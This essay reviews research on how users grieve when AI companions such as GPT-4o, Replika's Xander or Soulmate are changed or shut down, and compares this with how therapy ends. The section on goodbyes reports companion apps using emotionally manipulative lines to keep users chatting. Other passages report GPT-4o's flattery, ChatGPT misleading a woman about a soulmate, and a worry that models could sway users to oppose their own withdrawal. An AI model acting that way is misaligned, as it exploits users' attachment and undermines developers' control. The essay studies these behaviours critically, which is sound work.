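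For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), two researchers read 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One user wrote of a persona named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had lost, without warning, the model they treated as a partner in their creative business. Someone who has spent months learning how to get good work out of a model has reason to be upset about losing it, even if they feel no attachment to it.

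Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about users' rights (28% compared with 15%), but they were not reliably more likely to express grief. It seems that resentment of OpenAI's decision and grief for GPT-4o did not always go together. If so, giving users a choice of models would address the resentment but might do little for the grief once the old model is gone.

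The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, and nearly 60% of the posts fitted none of Lai's categories. A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), classified about 57,000 posts from the movement. Of these, 30% described using GPT-4o or gave opinions about how OpenAI had handled the matter, and nearly 10% were about user rights and AI governance. These figures don't show how many ChatGPT users agreed with the campaigners.

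*My Boyfriend is AI* examines the same kind of bond in a Reddit community, outside a protest. The researchers found six main themes in the community's posts. One was coping with model updates and loss, though pictures of couples and conversations about ChatGPT were more prominent. A member announced her engagement to a chatbot named Kasper after sending it photos of rings to choose from. An update that changed Kasper would threaten both a daily habit and a future she has told other people about.

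Reddit supplied only the community's top-ranked posts, the ones members found most moving or interesting. A post about getting used to the new model within a week would be unlikely to rank highly. The collection also ended in August 2025, so it could include only the first reactions to GPT-5.

### Andrea and Xander

In *Tinged with Heartbreak*, Hollis (2026) followed one person for longer, corresponding from May to October 2025 with Andrea, a middle-aged autistic businesswoman who had lost Xander, her Replika companion. Andrea described Xander as her first real friend in decades. She and Xander communicated in writing, which she preferred, and she didn't have to hide her autistic traits as she did at work. She could also get some of the comfort of touch without the sensory overload that physical contact caused her.

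Then an update changed Xander's way of speaking, gender, memory and relationship status. After a reset, only the name remained. Andrea tried to get Xander back with prompts and conversation logs that other users recommended, and she tried ChatGPT, Gemini and another companion app, Nomi. None of it worked, and she told Hollis that she could not "connect the same way with another AI again". She still would not delete Xander, and she kept paying for subscriptions while trying to get refunds for them.

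Hollis calls this disenfranchised grief, a term that the grief researcher Kenneth Doka uses for losses that other people don't recognise. Andrea tried not to cry in front of her husband, and even her therapist, a grief specialist, acknowledged the loss only from time to time. Doka has said that people can feel real grief when an AI relationship that was important to them ends or changes (interview in *Goodreads, bleak spam and bad dating apps*, Links I Would Gchat You).

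A single case can't show how common such grief is, and Hollis could not check most of what Andrea told her. But the case does show a person trying several ways to recover and failing at each, which a count of posts can't show. Andrea valued Xander for being predictable, which helps explain why the people who gain most from a companion may be badly placed to cope when it changes.

### Rupture, transfer or bereavement?

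Therapists would recognise parts of these stories, but they could interpret them in at least three ways, and each leads to a different prediction.

If the change is a rupture, the relationship is damaged but still exists, so repair should be possible. The reply "Let's change the subject" is much like a therapist's withdrawal, and some Replika users described it as rejection. The experiment in which the option to go back reduced mourning also fits the idea of a rupture, as does a #Keep4o post that offered OpenAI forgiveness if it kept GPT-4o forever.

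However, that user was forgiving the company, not the companion. When users feel that a company has taken their companion away, their quarrel is with the company, and the companion can't repair it. They also mostly wanted the change undone. A good repair in therapy leaves two people understanding each other better, but a user who gets the old model back has only what they had before, and now knows the companion could be changed again.

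A company can undo a change only while it keeps the old model. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports an OpenAI developer's explanation that training involves random factors, so the company could not train another model with GPT-4o's character. But OpenAI can run a saved copy, as it did in August 2025. This is why campaigners are asking for the trained model rather than the method used to train it.

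In a forced transfer, by contrast, the client gets a new therapist, for example when a trainee leaves a clinic and a colleague takes over the trainee's clients and notes. If a new model is like a new therapist, we would expect users to be wary at first and many to form a new bond in time. One #Keep4o user said that using a new model was "like meeting a new person".

Whether people then form a new bond is less clear. Andrea tried repeatedly and failed. Chinese users were divided in July 2026, when at least two major platforms removed companions that users had created. Some moved years of conversations into software on their own computers. Others refused because they thought the companion would not be the same even with all its memories (姜, 2026, *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天*). Lai found few posts about moving to another service, but nine days is too short to judge. Therapists don't expect a client to trust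 a new therapist within a week. People who adapted to GPT-5 over the autumn would also have had little reason to post about it.

When a client is transferred, the new therapist also has a different name and is openly a stranger. GPT-5, by contrast, appeared in the same app, often with access to the user's earlier conversations, and could answer to the name the user had given its predecessor. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that it was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Users might accept a successor more easily if the company introduced it as a successor, though they might also reject it at once.

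If the change is a bereavement, we would expect users to mourn and a replacement not to console them. Users' expectation that they would mourn, the language of many posts and Andrea's failed attempts with other chatbots support this reading. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) notes that such losses can come without any of the things that soften other separations, such as an illness that gives warning or a gradual loss of contact. This was true in August 2025 but less so in February 2026, when users had two weeks to prepare.

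The problem with this reading is that GPT-4o came back. Many users knew, or hoped, that the company could restore their companion, which gave them a reason to campaign instead of saying goodbye. Hollis uses another concept that fits better, Pauline Boss's "ambiguous loss", a loss that nobody can confirm or bring to an end. Families of missing people and of people with advanced dementia go through this. Xander was still in Andrea's app, under the same name, but she could neither talk to the Xander she missed nor bring herself to delete what was left.

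Users probably differ in which of these they go through. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that people's understanding of an ending depended on how final it seemed, how human the companion seemed, and whom or what they held responsible. The same person's experience can also change with the company's actions. A ChatGPT subscriber might have mourned GPT-4o on 7 August, felt by the end of the week that OpenAI had put things right, and mourned again in February.

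On the present evidence, I would not rely on users forming a new bond, because researchers have hardly tested it.

### When the old persona was the problem

Companies sometimes have good reasons to change a companion. Luka was responding to a regulator's concern about children. GPT-4o had a reputation for flattery, and critics had called one version borderline sycophantic (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes a woman named Small, whom ChatGPT twice led to expect a soulmate who never appeared. If a chatbot misleads people by telling them what they long to hear, its most devoted users may also be the most misled.

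Some people treat the attachment itself as a safety concern. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who warned that a model built to respond to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its own withdrawal. This could happen, but a campaign to save a model is weak evidence of it, since patients also campaign when a hospital wants to close a good clinic. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know whether users were better off with the old model, which they can't learn from users' grief or the number of posts.

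A company can't simply use the most promising remedy, offering users the old version back, if that version was harmful, for example because it encouraged their delusions. It could try to remove the harmful behaviour and leave the rest of the persona alone. In the experiment with better language skills, users hardly mourned a companion that had changed but still treated them well, which gives some reason for optimism.

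Flattery is a harder case, because it is part of how the companion treats the user. In the British experiment with warmer and cooler chatbots, the warmer versions were also more sycophantic, so a company that reduces flattery may accidentally reduce warmth too. Even if the warmth remains, a man whose companion has praised all his business ideas for a year may not recognise it when it advises him against quitting his job to pursue one.

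## How therapy ends and how companions are shut down

Therapists expect their clients to leave, and many plan for it from the first sessions. They call the end of treatment "termination", planned or not, and use the same word for the work that client and therapist do around it. AI companions usually have no planned ending, although the company that runs one can shut it down at any time.

### What a planned ending does

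Suppose the man who was afraid of flying has now flown to his daughter's wedding, and he and his therapist agree to stop. CBT therapists often space out the sessions before ending, from every two weeks to every month and then every few months, as Rabinowitz, Yim and Muran explain in *Termination of psychotherapy* (2025). In the last sessions they review what has changed, and the therapist points out that he was the one who got on the plane. They plan what he will try first if a bumpy flight brings the fear back, and when he should ring the therapist. They also talk about the ending itself, which may leave him both proud of himself and sorry to lose someone who knew how frightened he was.

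Experienced therapists of very different schools recommend much the same thing. Greenberg, Norcross and Zimmerman (2017), in *Expert Pantheoretical Advice for Psychotherapy Termination*, describe a survey of 65 experts from six schools, who answered 80 questions about what they do at the end of a successful treatment. The experts largely agreed on eight tasks:

- preparing openly for the end, including reminding the client of the date
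- discussing both people's feelings about it, including loss
- planning for future difficulties and a possible return to therapy
- helping the client use new skills outside therapy
- treating the client's development as unfinished
- expecting the gains to spread to other parts of life
- reviewing those gains and saying goodbye
- expressing pride in the client's progress and in the work together

A survey of experts can't show whether clients do better when therapists carry out these tasks, and the research that could is thin. Rabinowitz and colleagues screened 1,809 search results and included 67 studies of individual therapy with adults, but did not pool the results because the methods varied so much. Only two of the studies measured how much of a treatment was devoted to ending it. The share was about 8% for planned endings in one study and 17% in the other. In a course of 20 sessions,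 that is about 1.6 and 3.4 sessions.

Therapists who report a good ending also tend to report a good outcome. But therapy is easier to end well when the client has recovered, so the good outcome may be what causes the good ending. To test whether endings affect outcomes, researchers would have to randomly assign some clients to an abrupt ending, which would be hard to justify.

The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *How We Say Goodbye* (2008) reports that clients most often described pride, calm and a sense of accomplishment when therapy ended. It finds little support for psychotherapists' traditional view of termination as a loss that could reopen old griefs and bring symptoms back. In one study, 69% of clients appreciated the chance to discuss their reactions with the therapist. Clients with a history of loss found that discussion more important than others did.

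Most of those clients had been in therapy for a few months at most. Only two of the studies in the 2008 article covered longer treatments, and 17 years later Rabinowitz and colleagues still found large gaps in that research. A reader whose long-term therapy had ended because of a move commented under the article: "It's like when a family member dies, but there's no funeral." One comment is weak evidence, but two years of therapy is closer to what many companion users lose than 12 sessions at a university counselling centre.

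### Dropout, forced endings and abandonment

Many treatments end without any of this preparation. Researchers usually call it dropout when a client stops coming without the therapist's agreement. According to Greenberg and colleagues, about 20% of clients leave early with unsuccessful results. Others leave on their own because they feel better, and therapists don't always realise this. Clients are more likely than therapists to say that therapy ended because they had reached their goals. They also report dissatisfaction that therapists seldom mention.

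In a forced ending, the therapist has to stop, for example because a training placement finishes or a clinic closes. Clients then report more regret and a feeling that they still needed treatment. They are also more often hurt and angry when it is the therapist who ends therapy. Departing trainees tend to put off telling their clients. When a colleague takes over, the change goes more easily if the old and new therapists meet and the departing one gives the client time to deal with the loss.

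Bystedt, Rozental and colleagues surveyed 74 mostly Swedish clinicians for *Clinicians' Perspectives on Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments* (2014). One psychologist described ending treatments "in a clumsy way" after changing jobs, and leaving a patient with a disappointment that was hard to cope with. Only about 5% of the clinicians invited took part, so the survey can't show how often therapists end treatment badly.

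A forced ending becomes abandonment when the client still needs care and the therapist stops without giving notice or helping them find it elsewhere. The closest thing researchers have studied is "ghosting", in which a therapist stops replying. Ghosted clients felt frustrated, anxious and resentful. They often wondered what they had done to cause it, even though they blamed the therapist. These feelings faded with time.

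Relationships with AI companions can end in most of these ways, but the ending is not usually planned. A user who deletes the app has dropped out, and the company may never learn whether she was bored, hurt or busy with new friends. A company that runs out of money forces an ending on all its users. Switching the service off overnight without offering them help is close to abandonment. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, no major companion platform has built a deliberate ending into its product.

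Many users would not want a planned ending, because they came for companionship and not to solve a problem. But even a user who hopes to keep a companion for life needs to know what will happen if the company that runs it closes.

The end of therapy is also less final than the shutdown of a companion service. In one study, 78% of therapists left open the possibility of future contact with former clients, and in another, two-thirds of clients got back in touch within three years.

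### What companions reply when a user says goodbye

For most companion users, the nearest thing to an ending is logging off at night. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers ran this exchange 200 times on each app, and two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply used emotional manipulation to keep the user there.

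In a test of six companion apps, five answered goodbyes with emotionally manipulative attempts to keep the user talking in 374 of 1,000 cases (37.4%). The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which its makers designed for well-being, never did this in 200 attempts, so an app can let people leave politely.

About a third of the manipulative answers made the user feel they were leaving too soon. A fifth implied that the companion would suffer, as in "I exist solely for you, remember?" Others hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, and some described the companion holding the user back by force.

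It is harder to tell who is responsible for these lines. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a reply in which a jealous vampire grabs the user's arm may be what fans of that character want. Language models have also learned from many novels in which lovers beg each other to stay. De Freitas and colleagues argue that companies have a financial reason to keep people talking, which is true, but the audit can't show whether any company asked for such replies. A company could still detect and stop them.

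To test whether the replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative lines. After the friendly goodbye, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages. After the most effective line, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

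Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" line, and anger helped to explain why people sent more messages after each of the five lines. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. Of 250 people who had kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", but 43% were polite.

In a further experiment, "one more thing" worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't depend on a bond. It also seems to carry little risk for a company. Among 1,137 other people who read the same exchanges, those who saw the clingy or forceful lines were much more inclined to give up the app than those who saw a neutral goodbye, but those who saw "one more thing" were not.

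A minute and a half is a short time, and these people had no history with Jessie. The effect could be larger on someone who has loved a companion for two years, or smaller if they have heard the line many times. The replies matter most for a user who is trying to cut down, because that person has to say goodbye every night despite them. A therapist who answered a client's plan to leave with "I need you" would be using the client's attachment to keep them in therapy.

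### Soulmate and Moxie

In September 2023, users of the companion app Soulmate learned that it would close soon. They had a week left with their companions, according to Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, saw users discussing the closure online and got ethical approval for a study within about 24 hours. In the days before and after the shutdown, 58 users answered her open-ended questions.

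Banks found that most users whose companions were shut down described a complicated loss, both emotional and technical, and compared it to a death or called it one. Syracuse University's iSchool reports that a few were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught. In Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* (2025), a man called Mike said he felt he was losing the love of his life, a chatbot named Anne. Users like him knew they were talking to a chatbot, and Banks summed up their view as "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are".

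The week's notice gave people time to do some of what clients do at the end of therapy. They could say goodbye, and many worked through the coming loss with the companion. Users whose companion changes overnight don't get that chance, because it no longer responds as it used to.

Most of the 58 also captured their companion's persona so that they could recreate it on another platform, which no therapy client can do with a therapist. Banks collected her answers too close to the shutdown to tell how many were still talking to the copy a year later. She recruited through an online forum, so her sample probably leaves out people who were indifferent to the loss and deleted the app.

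Moxie was a robot for children aged five to ten, including neurodivergent children. Its maker, Embodied, shut down after a funding round collapsed. *Disrupted Companionship* summarises a case study by Cagiltay and colleagues, who found that the shutdown put a heavy emotional and technical burden on families. Parents had to cope with a robot that depended on a failing company's servers and a child upset about losing it. Embodied gave advance notice and released OpenMoxie, meant to let a community keep the robot's basic functions running. Cagiltay and colleagues argue that companies should plan for such shutdowns, with clear communication, a chance for emotional closure and ways to preserve some continuity.

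Warning users before a shutdown seems to help. *Disrupted Companionship* describes an experiment in which Kim and colleagues ended people's immersive conversations with an AI either suddenly or after a warning. The warning reduced feelings of loss, particularly among people who were more attached. This is better evidence of cause and effect than any account of a real shutdown, but losing a conversation partner in an experiment is a much smaller loss than losing a companion. The experiment also can't show how much notice is enough.

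Two Chinese companies responded differently when new rules on emotional dependence took effect on 15 July 2026. Sixth Tone reports that Alibaba's Qwen closed its companion features at once, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app before deleting them. Comparing the two groups of users could show whether the extra time helped, though Doubao's users were wary of the move because the sister app doesn't share Doubao's servers.

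### How users make sense of an ending

Poonsiriwong and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab wanted to know why the same event devastates one user and only annoys another. They collected 307,717 readable posts from five Reddit communities and used a language model to find those about a companion changing or ending. They then read about 800 of these posts closely, in several rounds, until further posts added nothing new.

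The language model flagged 86,551 posts as being about endings, which is probably too many. The researchers read 500 random posts and judged that 10% were about endings, which would be about 31,000 in the whole collection. Their conclusions come from the posts they read, so the likely overcount affects how common these experiences seem more than how the researchers describe them.

Many users thought of the companion as separate from the company's software. One wrote that a partner who had started on GPT was now "running in Kindroid." This belief affects how users respond when an update makes a companion distant. Those who think the company has trapped the real companion behind a filter will try to get her out, while those who think she has become someone else are more likely to look back on the relationship and mourn it. People who thought of the chatbot as a tool mostly complained about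 the service.

The researchers sorted these reactions into seven patterns. Users who still had hope were often the worst off. One kept loading archives of old conversations into new chatbots, watched each copy fail, and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". The option to save a persona helped many Soulmate users cope, but it may prolong the loss for someone like this.

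People who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find it easier to move on. One set strict rules, including no "one last message" and no replacement character, and relied on other people for support. Another realised through conversations with a companion that they were transgender, came out, and decided to leave because "I don't want to waste it by hiding in a digital space".

Choosing to leave may not be what helped. People may choose to leave because they are already ready to, just as therapy ends well for clients who have recovered. Such posts were also less common than the others, and people who leave and feel fine have little reason to come back and write about it.

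#### Designing an ending

The researchers used these patterns to develop four principles for companion apps. An app should offer a clear ending, help people turn back to the rest of their lives, use role play as practice for real conversations, and encourage human relationships over dependence on the companion. Their example screens show the companion as a small cloud, because people know clouds don't last. When a user does something difficult, such as contacting a friend despite being anxious, the app invites them to consider finishing with the companion. It reviews what they have learned, and the cloud tells them that they will take the skills with them when they leave.

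They also suggest that companies run old and new models side by side for a while, let the companion itself mention a coming change, and let users export their conversations in a readable format.

This closely resembles a planned ending in therapy, which also includes a review of gains, a look ahead and a goodbye. As with planned endings, nobody has tested whether it works. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that some users have no human relationships within reach to return to. Another risk is that if an app suggests an ending after a user mentions a new friend, a lonely user might learn not to mention friends.

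The suggestions about exports and overlapping models avoid this problem because they let the user decide whether the relationship should end.

### Comparing thirty disruptions

It is hard to tell from single cases like Soulmate and Moxie which features of a shutdown cause the harm. *Disrupted Companionship*, published in September 2026 by Chau Do and colleagues, compares 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. The researchers searched for news about 79 apps with at least a million downloads each and, separately, for services that had already closed. They sorted the disruptions into six types.

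| What the company changed | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew the service, persona or model | 11 | Soulmate closed |
| Limited how much users could chat or keep | 7 | Chai showed only the last 14 days of chat history |
| Limited what users could say or do | 5 | ChatGPT sent sensitive conversations to other models |
| Changed the underlying model | 4 | Character.AI introduced PipSqueak 2 |
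| Removed one way of reaching the companion | 2 | SpicyChat's iPhone app left the App Store |
| Removed a feature | 1 | Replika lost erotic role-play |

Safety or legal requirements led to 15 of the events, including Character.AI's exclusion of minors. Commercial trouble or strategy led to 11, and technical development led to five. One event is counted twice.

The researchers then rated each event as high or low on four risk factors that a company could assess before it acts:

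- **Relational discontinuity** is high if the change removes or severely restricts something people use to carry on the relationship. This was true of 22 events.
- **Population vulnerability** is high if the change directly affects a group such as children or people with mental health problems (nine events).
- **Communication deficit** is high if the company did not adequately explain the change beforehand (20 events).
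- **Transition-support deficit** is high if it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations, a refund or temporary access to the old model (22 events).

Soulmate's company gave users notice but no help with the transition, so the shutdown rates low on communication deficit and high on transition-support deficit. Moxie's maker gave both notice and practical help, but Moxie's users were children.

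The rating for relational discontinuity depends on whether a feature or model is still available, and a change in "interaction quality" alone counts as low. Three of the four model changes therefore scored low. A company that used this checklist could rate a change of personality as fairly safe, even though users in the experiments with imagined updates expected to mourn a companion that turned cold far more than one that had not changed.

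#### How the model works

The researchers could date 19 of the events and find enough discussion of them on Reddit. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments made in 44 companion forums between 90 days before each disruption and 14 days after it. Software trained on earlier Reddit posts labelled each post and comment for signs of loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts. The researchers also used a word list to score how positive and how emotionally charged the language of grief was.

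Simply comparing the averages before and after would be misleading, because a forum might already have been getting gloomier, or all of Reddit might have had a bad week. The researchers therefore also followed three forums that the disruptions did not affect, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. Slightly simplified, their model for one forum measure is:

η(t) = α + βt + λx(t) + θD(t) + ψtD(t)

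Here *t* is the day, counted from the disruption, and η is the expected level of an outcome, such as suicidal expression, on that day. The term α is the usual level, β is the trend before the disruption, and λx(t) adjusts for what was happening on the three comparison forums. D is 0 before the disruption and 1 from that day on, so the last two terms apply only from then. In those terms, θ is the immediate jump and ψ is the change in the daily trend afterwards.

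The researchers estimated the jump for all 19 events in one model, so the estimate for an event with noisy data is partly based on the other events. The model also estimates whether the jump was bigger for events that scored high on each risk factor.

For an average event, θ for suicidal expression was 0.1092. θ is on a logarithmic scale, so the odds of a post showing signs of suicidal expression rose by 11.5% (*e*^0.1092 ≈ 1.115). Odds are the share of posts with such signs divided by the share without them. If the share was 2.0% before the disruption, it would rise to about 2.2%. On a forum with 10,000 posts and comments, that is an increase from 200 to about 223.

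#### What changed on the forums

The table gives the immediate changes in odds. The ranges show where the model puts 95% of the probability.

| Measure | Change in odds | Range |
|---|---|---|
| **Average disruption** | | |
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1% to +25% |
| Anxiety | +10.1% | 0% to +21% |
| Stress | +5.8% | 0% to +12% |
| **Extra change with high relational discontinuity** | | |
| Suicidal expression | +45.6% | +10% to +91% |
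| Loneliness | +35.2% | +3% to +77% |
| Stress | +12.3% | −1% to +28% |
| Depression | +9.7% | −1% to +21% |
| **Extra change with no transition support** | | |
| Loneliness | +49.2% | +7% to +108% |
| Depression | +7.7% | −3% to +19% |

Four of these ranges include zero, among them the one for suicidal expression after an average disruption. The researchers kept such results because they used a different test, which allows up to 5% of the results they keep to point in the wrong direction. That is a reasonable way to search for patterns, but the 11.5% figure will probably attract the most attention, and the true change could be zero. The ranges for anxiety and stress only just exclude zero.

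The evidence is stronger for the larger effects, those of relational discontinuity on suicidal expression and of missing support on loneliness. If 2.0% of posts contained suicidal expression after a disruption that allowed the relationship to continue, the model would predict about 2.9% after an otherwise similar disruption that made continuing impossible.

These are still changes in what people write. The labelling software, which recognises words and short phrases, was about 90% accurate in earlier tests. Someone who writes that a company killed their companion and they can't go on may be suicidal, or may be angry and using strong language. A disruption may also change who is posting by bringing in newcomers.

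The extra loneliness after disruptions without support faded by about 3.8% a day. At that rate it would be gone in ten or eleven days, which fits with users adjusting or finding another companion. They may also have given up and left the forum, in which case the data would miss their continuing loneliness. The 14-day window is too short to show what happens in the following months, and Andrea was still trying to replace Xander long after two weeks.

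After disruptions with high relational discontinuity, grief language was more emotionally charged, as expected, but also more positive. Both ranges include zero, so the differences may be due to chance. The positive language may also reflect how people write about the dead. A farewell post that thanks a companion for three wonderful years contains many cheerful words, so it will score as happier on a word list than a complaint about a bug. Grief language was more negative where companies offered no support.

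Lack of notice had no clear immediate effect, which seems to contradict the experiment by Kim and colleagues. But the model allows only one date for each event. If a company announces a shutdown a week ahead, users start grieving before the service closes, and a single date can't mark both the announcement and the closure. Forums for events with no notice showed a slightly worsening trend in depression over the following days, though the range for that estimate also includes zero.

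The researchers also found no reliable difference for vulnerable groups. They could easily have missed one, because they had only 19 events, few of which affected such groups, and because young children who lose a companion robot don't post about it on Reddit.

When a change didn't cut off access entirely, the researchers included it only if there was a record of people objecting to it, so the sample probably makes disruptions look worse than they usually are. Companies that provide exports and refunds may also handle closures better in other ways, so this support may not explain the whole difference in loneliness.

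## Benefit and harm among adult users

Forum posts about shutdowns show how users react to losing a companion, but not whether it had helped them. Several experiments have found that people feel less lonely after talking to a companion, while surveys tend to find that the heaviest users are worse off. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments last between fifteen minutes and a month and mostly involve people who hadn't chosen a companion, whereas the surveys cover people who chose one and kept it.

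### Four weeks of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run with OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or whatever they liked. At the end, they compared the nine groups on loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

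None of the assigned conditions had a detectable effect on any of the four outcomes. This result corrects an earlier version of the paper. OpenAI's summary of the trial predates the correction and links voice to better well-being after brief use and worse outcomes after prolonged daily use. Anyone who cites the trial for or against voice chatbots is probably relying on the old results.

Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to end the month worse off, but the associations were small. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, put the coefficients in the first version at no more than 0.06 in either direction.

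Fang and colleagues did not randomise how long people talked, so other events in their lives could explain this link. Adjusting for how lonely each person was at the start helps, but a questionnaire on the first day could not capture later events. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably be lonelier by the fourth and might also talk to ChatGPT more. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports Fang's warning against concluding that more use will necessarily harm people.

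The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less after four weeks, but the time of year could explain both changes. People who join a study when they are lonely also tend to feel somewhat better a month later, whatever they do in between. Participants used the chatbot for an average of only a little over five minutes a day, so "heavy use" in this trial would be light use for many people with an AI companion.

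### Replika against word games

In their own trial, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or, as a comparison group, to play *New York Times* word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Both groups sat alone typing, sent in daily screenshots and had two interviews with the same researcher, so any effect of the routine or the attention should have been much the same in both. Fifteen per cent dropped out, slightly more of them from the word-game group.

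Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ reliably in loneliness or in social health, which was measured by a questionnaire about friendships, family and daily life. They also gave similar answers about how the daily task had affected their relationships. But with about 78 people in each group, the trial had only an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, which would be a fairly large effect. It could have missed a modest benefit or harm from Replika.

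The groups did differ in how much they wanted company. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Replika users averaged 1.95 after one week and the word-game players 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks and had disappeared by the third. Chatting may have made people keener to see their friends, or it may have left them wanting something that Replika didn't provide. The questions didn't cover whether people went and found company.

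Users who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships, with correlations between .61 and .71, but there was no reliable link between how humanlike they found it and their scores for social health. Their reports may still be accurate, since a questionnaire can miss a real improvement, but people who are fond of a companion may also credit it with changes that are hard to find in their other answers.

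Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had kept playing the word games or using Replika. Forty of 65 word-game players had, compared with 14 of 65 Replika users. This is evidence against the idea that almost anyone who tries a companion for a few weeks will get hooked. It is much weaker evidence about people who seek one out, since the trial assigned Replika to its users and paid them to use it.

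### Fifteen minutes, and then a week

The best evidence that companions relieve loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes either chatting with a chatbot called Jessie, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with Jessie but believed she was a person. Everyone rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

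| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as a person did, but that person was a stranger paid to chat by text. The groups were also small, partly because about half of the 601 people recruited failed a comprehension check and were excluded, though the results held when the researchers included them. Loneliness fell reliably with the chatbot and did not fall reliably with YouTube. This doesn't show that it fell more with the chatbot, and the difference between the two falls was less than 4 points.

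A larger experiment with 1,381 people gives a better comparison. Everyone talked for 15 minutes to the same underlying model, which was given different instructions for each group. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with a formal assistant that avoided emotional replies. It didn't change with a chatbot that would only do tasks like arithmetic and grammar. The companion's advantage over the assistant was 0.38 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and seemed to come mainly from making people feel heard. The chatbot's manner therefore affects how much loneliness falls, at least during a 15-minute conversation.

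De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the relief lasts. They asked one group to talk to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, and a control group only to rate their loneliness once a day. In the chatbot group, average loneliness fell from 36.6 before each chat to 30.7 after it, a drop of 0.20 standard deviations. After their chats, they were also less lonely than the control group, and the difference was reliable on four of the seven days.

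Each group had just over 400 people, and 23% of the chatbot users dropped out, compared with 14% of the controls. Using the chatbot took about 20 minutes a day, while completing only the ratings took less than two, so some people probably left because of the effort. Others may have left because the chats didn't help them, which would make the chatbot look more effective than it was, but the results were similar when De Freitas and colleagues included the dropouts. Participants could also have guessed what answer the researchers hoped for, since they answered the questions just before and just after the chat. A further experiment in which participants answered only after the chat still found a benefit.

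Loneliness fell gradually in both groups at about the same rate, so the chatbot users' advantage over the control group did not grow during the week. The chatbot users' loneliness scores just before their chats averaged 36.6 over the week, while the control group averaged 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. It looks as if most of the relief had worn off by the next day and each new chat restored it. In the British experiment with warmer and cooler chatbots, the improvement in mood from warmth also did not show up in mental health scores after a month.

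### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* surveyed American Character.AI users who had already used the service for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters. They rated their well-being at the start and again about a year later, using six statements about satisfaction, mood, loneliness, belonging and support.

Use of Character.AI often became more personal over the year. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number who described some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship later.

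How much people used chatbots at the start had no reliable direct link with their well-being a year later. Continued use was linked to well-being through time spent with other people. At the second survey, someone whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, and less time with others went with lower well-being. Multiplying the two links gives a difference in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations, or roughly 0.03 points on the seven-point scale, which is very small for one person. A few people could still be affected much more than the average, but the survey doesn't identify who they might be.

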